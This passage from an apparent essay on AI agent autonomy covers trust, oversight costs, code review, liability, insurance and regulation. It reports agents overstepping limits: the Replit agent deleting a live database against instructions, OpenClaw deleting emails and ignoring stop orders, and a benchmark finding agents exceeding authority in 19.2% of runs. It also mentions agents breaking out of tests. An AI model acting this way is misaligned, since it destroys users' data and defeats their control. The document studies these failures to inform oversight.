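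Students trusted the agent about as much on the file check as on the trivial tasks, even though a wrong choice could mean submitting the wrong version of an assignment. The agent only recommended a file, and students could look at it before submitting. Pochampally and colleagues say students reacted to the email as they did because nobody could undo the action and another person would see it.

The students also rated the email as the least successful task by a wide margin, so poorer work may account for part of the lost trust. Poorer work explains less of the demand for approval, which was almost two points higher than for any other task. The study had only 20 students and one task of this kind, so it can't show whether it mattered more that the email was irreversible or that it involved an outsider. Its broader result matches the plant experiments, where people lost trust in one controller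 but not in the others. A user who regrets one email may stop the agent from sending messages but still let it search files as freely as before.

### Whether supervision wears out the supervisor

Calibrated trust depends on people being able to judge an agent's work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that using agents erodes that ability. People who hand over a kind of work get less practice at it, so they become worse at spotting mistakes and at taking over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge (1983) first made this argument about industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation*, where she argued that better automation leaves operators less prepared for its rare failures.

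Agents make oversight harder because the same person has to pursue their own goal, approve actions, follow the agent's plan and foresee the consequences, while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also describe a feedback loop in training. Developers use human feedback to improve their models, so careless approvals could teach a model that its bad actions were acceptable.

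Experiments on older automation support part of this argument. In studies that Lee and See summarise, people caught almost all of an automated system's failures when watching it was their only job, but missed many when they also had other tasks and the system was highly reliable. Experienced pilots did no better. Someone who supervises several coding agents while answering messages is in much the same position.

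The evidence that using agents causes a lasting loss of skill is weaker. Much of the research cited in Mitchell and colleagues' position paper concerns chatbots, essay writing or older machines. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than beginners do, so they don't seem to be losing interest, but the number of interruptions doesn't show whether they were well timed.

If the argument is right, approval rates and long clean records become less informative over time, because the people supervising the agent notice less. This loss of attention may be reversible. In one flight simulation, participants who took over an automated monitoring task for ten minutes were substantially better at detecting the automation's later failures. Mitchell and colleagues propose similar measures for agents, such as deliberate pauses, rotation of supervisors, and practice to maintain their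 skills.

### When autonomy runs ahead of reliability

In July 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no further changes. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, which limits what the agent can reach whether or not it follows instructions.

A similar failure happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta who studies such failures. She told OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete but to do nothing until she agreed. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts that the agent began deleting messages from her inbox and ignored her orders to stop, and she had to run to her computer to halt it. The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but that was poor evidence of how the agent would behave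 on her real inbox, which was much larger. The instruction to wait seems to have dropped out when the agent condensed its working memory.

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how often agents exceed their instructions, which single incidents cannot show. The researchers, most of them at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, collected 44 real cases of this behaviour and turned them into 286 test tasks. For each task, they specified what the user asked for, what counts as finishing and which actions the user had not permitted. In one task, the agent may consult a programming forum about an error but may not post there under the user's name.

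The researchers ran four models on every task, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. More reasoning made almost no difference overall, and combinations that finished more tasks were no better at staying within their authority. In matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary task pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions (17.6%).

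Zhang and colleagues built the tasks around situations that had already led agents to overstep, and deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible, so the 19.2% is not the rate in everyday use. If such situations arise in one ordinary task in twenty, the everyday rate would be about 1%. At that rate, a user with ten tasks a week would still have a 95% chance of encountering at least one case of overstepping within about 31 weeks.

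The figure could also be too low, because the scoring covers only the forbidden actions that the researchers listed for each task. Tasks were limited to five minutes, and longer ones may offer more chances to overstep. *DelegationBench* (2026) also notes that the test measures overreach but not the opposite error, such as refusing to do something the user has permitted, so an agent that did nothing would score perfectly on authority.

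A good record in one product is weak evidence about another product with the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs in two of the harnesses but in 18.9% in the third. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This difference persisted after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, effort and field, but it may not be causal, since some tasks may prompt both more questions and fewer mistakes. If consulting the user does reduce overstepping, users will have to accept more interruptions to get reliable agents, which brings back the fatigue.

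### Did companies retreat in 2026?

A survey by the technology site VentureBeat seems to show many companies withdrawing autonomy from their agents. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in July, 75% of organisations with autonomous agents let them make some changes to live systems without human review, or planned to within a year. In August the share was 56%, and the share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future had risen from 20% to 42%.

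The two samples are only partly comparable, because VentureBeat surveyed a different group of readers and panel members each time, and they chose whether to take part. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations that use autonomous agents. In a random sample of 118, the 56% figure would have a margin of error of about nine points either way, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain a fall of 19 points. But that calculation does not account for differences in who chose to respond.

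People with the final say on AI purchases made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August, but this difference doesn't explain the fall. They were more permissive than respondents as a whole in both months, so their larger share should have raised the August figure. Within this group the fall was even steeper, from 88% to 61%.

Plumb also reported that the share of companies using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies rarely adopt software that fast, so it seems more likely that the August survey reached a different set of companies. If so, that difference may also explain some of the fall in autonomy.

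The headline figure also includes organisations that were only working towards allowing unreviewed changes. In August, 32% of organisations with agents already allowed such changes and 24% were working towards it. The whole decline could come from companies that dropped or postponed their plans, without any agent losing a permission it already had.

Failures after release might have made companies more cautious. Among respondents whose organisations test agents before release, 61% said that in the past year at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers saw. Reports that summer of agents breaking out of tests may also have worried companies, though Plumb notes that the data do not establish a cause. A modest fall is plausible, but one as large as reported is doubtful.

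Even if agents really were losing autonomy on live systems, that would not mean they were losing it everywhere. That August, auto mode became the default for many Claude Code users. A company can let an agent write code for hours without approvals and still require a person to decide when to release it to customers.

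## The cost of checking and the reorganisation of work

Users who know how often an agent fails still have to decide whether to check its work. Checking takes time and misses some errors, so it stops being worthwhile once the agent is reliable enough.

### When checking stops paying

Let p be the agent's success rate, which users have to estimate from experience, and let v be the cost of reviewing one piece of work. (In the delegation rule above, v was the value of a success.) A review misses an error with probability m. Repairing a caught error costs f, and an uncaught error causes a loss of L.

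Without a review, the expected cost of errors is (1 − p)L. With a review, the user always pays v. If the agent has failed, the user also pays f or L, depending on whether the reviewer catches the error. The expected cost is then

v + (1 − p)[(1 − m)f + mL]

Comparing the two shows that a review saves (1 − p)(1 − m)(L − f) and costs v. Checking therefore stops paying when

(1 − p)(1 − m)(L − f) < v

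Suppose a review takes 10 minutes and misses one error in five. A caught error takes 30 minutes to repair and an uncaught one wastes 300 minutes, so (1 − m)(L − f) is 0.8 × 270, or 216 minutes. If the agent succeeds 95% of the time, a review saves 0.05 × 216 = 10.8 minutes on average, slightly more than it takes. At 98% it saves only 4.3 minutes, so checking is no longer worthwhile. If an uncaught error wastes 3,000 minutes, checking is worthwhile until the success rate exceeds about 99.6%.

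| Agent's success rate | L = 300: cost with review | L = 300: cost without | L = 3,000: cost with review | L = 3,000: cost without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14.2 minutes | 15 minutes | 41.2 minutes | 150 minutes |
| 98% | 11.7 minutes | 6 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 99.8% | 10.2 minutes | 0.6 minutes | 11.2 minutes | 6 minutes |

One team can therefore be right to let a 98% reliable agent work unchecked, while another is right to read everything the same agent produces.

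Long tasks complicate the decision because there is more to read. If a review takes an hour instead of ten minutes, checking at L = 300 is worthwhile only if the agent fails more than 28% of the time. At L = 3,000 and a 95% success rate, the hour-long review is still worthwhile, but the expected loss, including the review, is 91 minutes. Someone who could reliably do the job in less time than that would do better not to delegate it.

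The quality of the review matters as much as its length. If a user approves without reading, m is 1 and the review saves nothing, however large the loss.

Review also makes an agent look more reliable than it is. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time and reviewers catch 80% of its errors, 99% of the delivered work is correct. A manager who judges the agent by the delivered work may decide that review is unnecessary and stop it, which would raise the error rate from 1% to 5%. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this effect masking and argues that an agent's autonomy should depend on its results before anyone corrects them.

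The rule applies to each piece of work separately, so a team can check some tasks and skip others. Suppose an agent with a 98% success rate does 100 tasks, and 20 of them involve unfamiliar code and account for 1.5 of the two expected errors. Reviewing one of those 20 saves about 16 minutes on average, compared with little more than one minute for one of the other 80.

Agents differ in how easily a team can pick out their errors. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits and looked for the policy that needed the least clinician review to make the combined work of agent and clinician 76% reliable. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but clinicians would have had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

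### Why software came first

Most of these costs are low in software development. Automated tests can check a change in minutes without anyone's attention, and version control lets a team undo it if they notice a problem in time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a similar explanation for the early success of chatbots and image generators, whose output people can judge with almost no effort.

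Checking a clinical audit is much harder. One question Chatrath and colleagues use is whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. To check the agent's answer, a clinician has to find the patient's normal creatinine level (a blood marker of kidney function), the time of the scan and the later readings, and rule out chronic dialysis. These steps repeat much of the original work. The agent has to cite the records it relied on, which helps, but the clinician must still look for records it missed.

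Legal work is often hard to check because errors surface late. A badly drafted clause may do no harm until the parties fall out years later, so nobody can test it today, and a lawyer learns little if last month's contracts have caused no trouble so far. Finance is mixed, because software can check that accounts balance but not whether a loan was wise.

Firms in these fields can't easily outsource the checking either. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026), a theoretical work about voice-driven AI, argues that reviewers need to know the particular organisation, so general-purpose reviewers would do the job badly. It gives this as one reason regulated sectors have hesitated to adopt AI even where it raises productivity.

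Law, medicine and finance may therefore grant autonomy more slowly than software does, even with equally capable agents. Wang and colleagues estimate that 70% of legal work is digital, so a lack of digital work is not the main obstacle in law. But differences within a field can be as large as those between fields. A paralegal can confirm in a minute that a cited case exists, while a programmer who changes a payment system may be unable to recall the money it sends. A law firm could reasonably give an agent more freedom with case citations than a bank gives one with payment software.

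### Code review as a bottleneck

Automated tests have not removed the need for human review, and by 2026 review was slowing down many software teams. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can inspect before it is merged into the main code. Agents have made pull requests much less work to write, but reviewers have no more time to check them.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides the broadest evidence that faster coding gets held up at later stages. The study followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub before and after they adopted AI tools. It matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, when AI tools were less common. Autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together increased commits (saved bundles of changes) by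 180%, but projects by only 50%. Releases rose by only 30%, though this figure excludes autonomous agents, whose contribution the researchers could not isolate.

Interactive agents alone raised the number of lines changed by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. Demirer and colleagues found no lasting effect when they applied the same method to a paid GitHub subscription without AI features, so the gains in commits are unlikely to reflect only a burst of enthusiasm around adoption.

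They explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for missing human effort. If human effort stays fixed and the amount of code grows without limit, output at the next stage rises by a factor of

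(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution and θ is the percentage by which output initially rises when code increases by 1%. With σ at 0.25 and θ at 0.5, the factor is the cube root of 2, or 1.26. Unlimited free code would raise output by only 26%, and 2.8 times as much code already achieves 24%.

These results do not show that review is the only constraint, because the later stages also include deciding what to build and preparing a release. Agents tend to write wordier code, which inflates line counts. The study relies mainly on public projects and does not measure software quality directly.

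Data from inside companies give more direct evidence about review. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, reports that over a year at Meta, lines per human-submitted change rose by 106% and changes per developer by 51%. If both figures apply to the same work, each developer produced about three times as much code for others to read. Agents accounted for more than 80% of the growth in changes, and the share of changes that reviewers got to within 24 hours fell.

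An earlier analysis by Faros AI, an engineering-analytics company, covered more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports that the analysis found teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests in 2025, but that review time rose by 91% and the number of bugs by 9%.

Developers also describe review as a bottleneck. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the publication LeadDev. In the survey, 45% named review capacity as the biggest constraint on delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits from this result.

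Merge times seem to contradict this evidence. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from all five agents it studied were merged faster on average than those from humans, although those from four of the five drew more comments. These merges may be faster because agents' changes are smaller or because people examine them less. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) found that 58% of agents' pull requests and 75% of humans' received no explicit review, so merge speed is a poor measure of how carefully people checked the changes.

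The burden of review is also uneven. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) analysed 33,707 pull requests from agents and found that 28.3% merged instantly, while others led to long exchanges or were abandoned after feedback. Using simple features, such as the size of the change and the types of file, a model could flag 20% of the pull requests and catch 69% of those that took the most effort to review. That would help a team plan its reviewers' time, but it wouldn't reliably identify faulty changes, since a change that takes a lot of effort to review may be sound and a one-line change can be disastrous.

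### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

A team can add reviewers, or reorganise its work so that less of it needs human review. Economic history suggests that reorganisation can take much longer than buying the new technology.

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (Paul David, 1990) studies the best-known example, the electrification of American factories. Thomas Edison's first central power stations opened in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the factories' mechanical power. They took roughly another two decades to reach half.

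In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners stacked the machines on several floors to keep them close to the main shaft. Many of the first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some energy but changed little else. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Factories could then spread over a single floor, arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. But this layout required new buildings, and the old ones were still usable.

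Annual productivity growth in American manufacturing was about five percentage points higher in the 1920s than in the previous decade. David statistically linked roughly half of this acceleration to the spread of electric motors, which came about forty years after the first power stations.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson generalised the argument in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A major new technology requires investment in new processes, skills and software, much of which national statistics do not record as investment. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are making these investments, because part of their output goes uncounted, and too high later, when they use the uncounted assets to produce more. After correcting for such investments related to computer hardware and software, they estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9%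 higher than official measures showed.

A software team can go through a small version of the same curve. Suppose it normally finishes 100 units of work a month but spends a fifth of its time for six months preparing its systems for agents. Its visible output falls to 80 units a month, and a manager who judged the project after five months would see only the loss. By the end of the six months, the team has lost 120 units. If output then rises to 130 a month, the team needs four more months to make up the loss.

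For agents, much of this investment consists of documents and software:

- Written specifications tell the agent what counts as finished, which raises p.
- Automated tests find errors without taking up a reviewer's time, which lowers v and m.
- Narrow access rights limit L, because an agent that cannot reach the customer database cannot delete it.
- Logs show what the agent did, which makes errors cheaper to repair.

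Staff also spend less time doing the work and more time specifying it, supervising it and handling exceptions. Reviewers want whoever submits the code to take on some of the effort. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and found that the practitioners did not reject agents' code on principle, but wanted changes of limited scope, with a stated reason, evidence of testing, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged.

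### A product with no hand-written code

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes one such reorganisation at OpenAI, where a team started with an empty repository in late August 2025 and decided that Codex, the company's coding agent, would write every line. Five months later, the product had about a million lines of code and hundreds of internal users. The team, which grew from three engineers to seven, had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests and estimated that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

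Progress was slow at first. Lopopolo attributes this to a lack of necessary tools and structure in the agent's environment, not to the agent's ability. When Codex failed, the engineers asked what was missing and had Codex build it. They moved design decisions out of chat threads and people's heads into the repository so that Codex could read and use them. They also wrote strict rules about which parts of the program could depend on which others, and enforced them with automated checks.

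As output grew, human testing became the bottleneck. The team let Codex start its own copy of the application for each change, operate it through a browser and read its logs. Codex could then reproduce a bug, fix it and confirm the fix by using the product. Agents took over almost all code review, and human review became optional.

This removed a large amount of work. Each engineer averaged 3.5 pull requests a day. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) reports that a programmer at Google spends about 60 minutes of active work on each change between submitting it for review and merging it. At that rate, 3.5 pull requests would take nearly half of an eight-hour day.

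The agent also created work by copying poor patterns already in the code. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up until they wrote down their standards and had agents apply them regularly. Lopopolo warns that the results depend on this repository's structure and may not carry over to others without similar investment. The account gives no error rate. The team also had no old code to adapt and no outside customers beyond a group of early testers. An established company would usually have both, so its position would be more like that of an owner of a working steam-powered factory.

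### Whether agents can do the checking themselves

Agents can help reorganise the work around them by writing tests, documents and reviews, which electric motors could not do for factories. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents have made mandatory human review redundant. On this view, people who read large amounts of plausible code start approving it because it looks right, so their review delays the work and provides little assurance. Monperrus proposes having independent agents review agents' code and keeping human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and cases where the law requires a named person to answer for the result.

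The main weakness of this proposal is that the writer and the reviewer may miss the same errors, especially if both use the same model. Monperrus acknowledges the problem and suggests requiring agreement between several reviewers built on different models. The article is a position paper and offers no new data on how well that works.

Under the checking rule, even an imperfect agent reviewer could make some human reviews no longer worthwhile. Suppose an agent writes correct code 95% of the time and a second agent catches 80% of the errors, leaving 1% of the work faulty. If a human would catch 80% of the remaining errors, human review saves about 2 minutes at L = 300 and 24 minutes at L = 3,000. A review that takes ten minutes is then worthwhile only at the higher value of L. Even if shared blind spots meant that the second agent caught only 40% of the errors, human review at L = 300 would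 save about 7 minutes, which is still less than the time it takes.

Anthropic has moved towards this division of work. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) reported that code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. After the company introduced a team of reviewing agents, the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the agents' findings as incorrect, but that figure does not show how many errors the agents missed. A review cost $15 to $25 on average. At $100 an hour, $20 pays for 12 minutes of an engineer's time, so an agent review was not clearly cheaper than a short human one.

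At that point humans still had to approve every change. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) reports that by July the team had dropped human review for changes to the outer layers of the product, though designated staff still approved changes to the core. Cat Wu, one of the team's leaders, said dropping that review had taken more than six months. The team stopped human review of particular files once the automated reviewer was catching all the issues there. However, the team could only count issues that somebody had found, and Anthropic sells the reviewer. When a change caused an incident, the team added it to a set of tests that later versions of the reviewer had to pass.

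Other organisations seem to be handing over review with less preparation. In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code that those agents had written, while only 14% had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. This fits the prediction in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that a shortage of human checking will not hold back deployment, because firms under competitive pressure will skip checks and let hidden risks build up. This shortage can therefore lead firms to give agents too much autonomy as well as too little.

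Agents' tests do not fully replace independent checks. Bhati describes research by Chen and colleagues in which agents wrote tests about as often on tasks they failed as on tasks they solved, and many of the tests displayed what the program did without checking that it was right. Meta got better results by filtering generated tests. Of the test cases its system generated for Instagram, 75% could be built, 57% passed reliably and 25% covered code that existing tests had missed. Engineers accepted 73% of the recommendations that remained after filtering.

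So far, agents have sped up reorganisation but have not automated it. In both company cases, agents did most of the writing and much of the checking, but people decided what to build, which standards to enforce and when to stop reading the results. The work took five or six months, far less than the decades that factories needed, though these were AI companies reorganising their own software teams. A hospital could have an agent draft its procedures and tests in a day, but its clinicians would still have to confirm that the tests catch the errors that harm patients.

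## Liability, regulation and earlier automatic machines

An organisation may withhold autonomy from an agent that its staff trust, because the two face different losses when the agent fails. Suppose a success on some task is worth $100 and a failure costs the staff $100 in rework. The staff would delegate under the rule above once the agent succeeds more than half the time. But suppose one failure in 1,000 also leads to a $1 million claim from a customer. That raises the average cost of a failure to $1,100, or 11 times the gain from a success, so the organisation should wait for a success rate of about 92%. Reaching that rate takes about 17 months longer than reaching 50%, assuming a four-month doubling time and GPT-5's slope.

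### Who answers for an agent's errors

Nobody can sue an AI agent, so a person or a company has to answer for what it does, and the obvious candidate is the company that deploys it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions.

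Suppliers may be liable too. Policyholder Pulse, a blog on insurance law, lists *Mobley v. Workday*, a class action in California, among discrimination claims over AI systems' decisions. The job applicants are suing the maker of the screening software, not the employers that used it. In 2024 the court let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In Europe, a product liability directive adopted in 2024 treats software as a product, so individuals can claim against the maker of a defective AI agent, but a business cannot claim under the directive if an agent deletes its database.

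Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that companies are still trying to work out who pays when an agent with wide permissions makes a bad decision halfway through a long task. Until courts settle the question, a cautious legal department will assume that its own company pays.

### Insurance

Ordinary liability policies may already cover some AI losses because they don't exclude them, as the lawyer Alana McMullin explains in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Suppose the company in the example has such "silent" cover and pays only the first $100,000 of a claim. A failure then costs it $200 on average, and delegation becomes worthwhile at a success rate of 67%. If the premium doesn't depend on how the company uses agents, the insurer bears most of the risk of delegating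 too early. An exclusion would return that risk to the company and raise the required success rate back to 92%.

Insurers now have several exclusions to choose from. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three in 2026. The insurer Berkley introduced a broader one of its own in 2025.

| Exclusion | Type of policy | Losses it removes |
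|---|---|---|
| ISO CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) arising from generative AI |
| ISO CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI |
| ISO CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' liability, professional errors, fiduciary liability | Any use or development of AI, including failure to notice AI content from a third party |

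These exclusions make every use of generative AI riskier for the company, supervised or not, so they do not cap autonomy. As ISO's parent company describes them, ISO's three exclusions don't depend on whether a person approved the agent's action, so a company could not regain coverage by continuing to require approval. The exclusions matter less for coding agents than for agents that give medical advice, because standard general liability policies already exclude most damage to electronic data.

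It is unclear how many insurers will use them. In *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026), Jones Day expects the ISO wording to spread even though it is optional, because insurers rely heavily on ISO forms. McMullin expects rapid adoption, though she thinks some insurers will hesitate because broad exclusions make a policy harder to sell.

Cyber insurance covers more of what could go wrong with a software agent. Claims Journal found that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying their wording, not adding exclusions. But most cyber policies cover losses from a security event, such as a break-in. An agent that a company has authorised to repair security flaws might instead exploit one, move through the network and expose customers' data, with no attacker and no unauthorised access at the start. Some insurers may also decide that a costly decision by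 an agent working as designed is not a cyber loss. A company that grants an agent more access may therefore find it harder to show that its policy covers a loss.

*AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports a gloomier view from Erin Kenneally, who says that insurers are removing AI coverage from policies faster than they are adding it. Her company sells evidence about AI risks to insurers, so it benefits from concern about those risks. Both accounts could be right if general liability insurers are withdrawing coverage while cyber insurers are not.

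Some insurers, including Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL, sell cover for AI problems such as models that underperform or produce false statements. Separately priced cover would not change the 92% in the example much, because the insurer has to charge at least the $900 it expects to pay per failure. It mainly helps companies that could not survive a $1 million claim. The cover is hard to price because there are few past claims. Insurers also rely on claims being mostly independent, but a fault in one widely used model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

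One new kind of insurance would limit autonomy directly, because the insurer would decide some of what an agent may do. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), the start-up Harbor raised $10 million to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rule, partly because technical standards were late. It will now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to a list of sensitive uses, which according to the National Law Review includes employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

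Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An agent that gets a new model every few months could soon lose the exemption if regulators treat a new model as a significant change.

*Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Providers must enable these people to understand the system's limits, monitor it, override or reverse its output, stop it safely, and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on a machine. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and context of use.

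Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that humans be able to intervene, but sets no general cap on autonomy. An agent that controls safety valves in a water network could work all night without approvals, as long as a trained person could follow what it was doing and stop it. The one exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for police and border control.

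The word "effectively" may be the stricter limit. A stop button is of little use if the agent finishes before anyone understands what it is doing, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Singapore's framework for agents goes further on particular actions. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the framework calls for human approval at significant checkpoints, triggered by high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour or limits that the user has set.

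Ordinary coding agents fall outside the EU's high-risk list, so Article 14 explains almost none of the limits that software teams put on their agents' autonomy in 2026. The article may already influence hospitals and banks choosing systems they expect to keep past 2027.

### Agents in healthcare

Liability already restrains medical agents, regardless of when Article 14 takes effect. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States between August and December 2025. Nearly all said current systems need continuing human oversight, especially for diagnosis, and one called the systems "0% autonomous".

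Aránguiz Dias and colleagues write that American malpractice law holds doctors responsible both for following an AI system's harmful recommendations and for ignoring its helpful ones. One interviewee said surgeons "are on the hook", so they may not trust the tool. The same interviewee described software that helps to program deep brain stimulators, implants that send electrical pulses to the brain. The software cut the clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes to five, but the clinician still reviews the settings before they take effect. Start-ups have concentrated on billing and insurers' approvals, where an error rarely harms a patient.

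Besides liability, missing capability explains some of the autonomy that hospitals appear to withhold from agents. One interviewee asked a group of agents which clinical trials a patient could join, and they found four on some runs and none on others. Another pointed out that even ordering a wheelchair involves nurses, doctors and administrators, so an agent that only fills in the forms leaves much of the work undone.

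Aránguiz Dias and colleagues conclude that systems sold as increasingly agentic operate with "decreasing autonomy in deployment". Their interviews support the claim that hospitals tightly constrain these systems, but without an earlier measurement they can't show that autonomy is falling. The sample leans towards academic medical centres and technology companies, and the interviews predate the models of 2026.

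Their statement that no fully autonomous system exists in clinical care is also too strong. In 2018 American regulators authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes without a clinician interpreting them. Its maker has said it accepts liability for the system's errors. IDx-DR does a narrow task and is not an agent in the modern sense, but its example suggests that doctors can let a machine decide when somebody else is liable for the decision.

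### Autonomy that an agent earns

An organisation can loosen its oversight of an agent as evidence accumulates, rather than keep oversight fixed. Bengio and colleagues recommend this "graduated autonomy", in which agents that prove reliable need fewer approvals and autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". They want developers to base the level of oversight on performance data.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) sets out a procedure for giving agents authority in stages. It calls authorisation, not capability, the critical bottleneck, since organisations can describe what an agent can do but struggle to decide what it should be allowed to do. For each deployment, the organisation lists which actions are permitted, conditional or prohibited, and names the people who own the deployment and accept its risk. The agent starts with conservative settings, preferably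 on work where errors do little harm and can be reversed. It gets more authority only after passing "promotion gates", which specify the evidence required, and each expansion requires new tests and signatures.

Both proposals cap autonomy at the start and let it rise later, but neither gives numbers for how reliable an agent must be. The World Economic Forum wants evidence tied to the exact version of the system in use, but a new model can be released long before an organisation running ten tasks a week can show that its agent fails less than 1% of the time. It would have to rerun a large set of tests on each new version, which the playbook also recommends, and accept that test results can be misleading, as they were with Summer Yue's test inbox.

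The healthcare interviews point to a second difficulty, which is that a better record does not change who is liable. A surgeon who is still liable may go on checking an agent that has passed every gate. The named risk owner in a company is in a similar position, because that person gets the blame for a failure while other people save time. Naming an owner can still speed up approval where nobody previously had the authority to give it.

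Practice has not followed this model closely. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it gave agents more autonomy without programmers first showing that the agents had earned it on the programmers' own projects. Anthropic relied instead on its classifier and on evidence pooled from all its users.

### Lifts and driverless cars

Earlier machines also worked under human attendants before people let them run alone. For lifts and cars, the wait was long.

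| Machine | Demonstration | First unattended use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts | 1890s | 1890s in houses and small buildings; 1950 in a large office building | 1950s and 1960s |
| Driverless cars | 1987 on an empty motorway | 2015 for a single ride; 2020 as a public service | Not yet; several American cities by 2026 |

In the 1890s the American manufacturer Otis was already selling push-button lifts that passengers operated themselves. These lifts handled only one call at a time, which suited a house but not an office tower. Large buildings kept operators, who controlled the speed, lined the car up with the floor and worked the doors. Engineers automated those jobs one by one over the next half century, and in 1950 Otis installed operatorless lifts in the Atlantic Refining Building in Dallas.

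By then building owners had strong reasons to want automatic lifts. They had to pay operators' wages, and in September 1945 a strike by lift operators and other building workers had stopped much of New York's office work for several days. Manufacturers reassured nervous passengers with door sensors, emergency telephones and stop buttons. Operators had become rare by the 1970s.

Cars followed a similar path, with more public argument. In 1987 a team led by the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns had a computer drive a van along an empty motorway. In 1995 researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a car that steered itself for about 98% of the roughly 2,850 miles. They worked the accelerator and brakes themselves and steered by hand for the remaining distance, more than 50 miles. Google's self-driving car project, now the company Waymo, gave its first ride on public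 roads with nobody at the wheel in 2015. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020, and by early 2026 it was giving about 400,000 paid rides a week.

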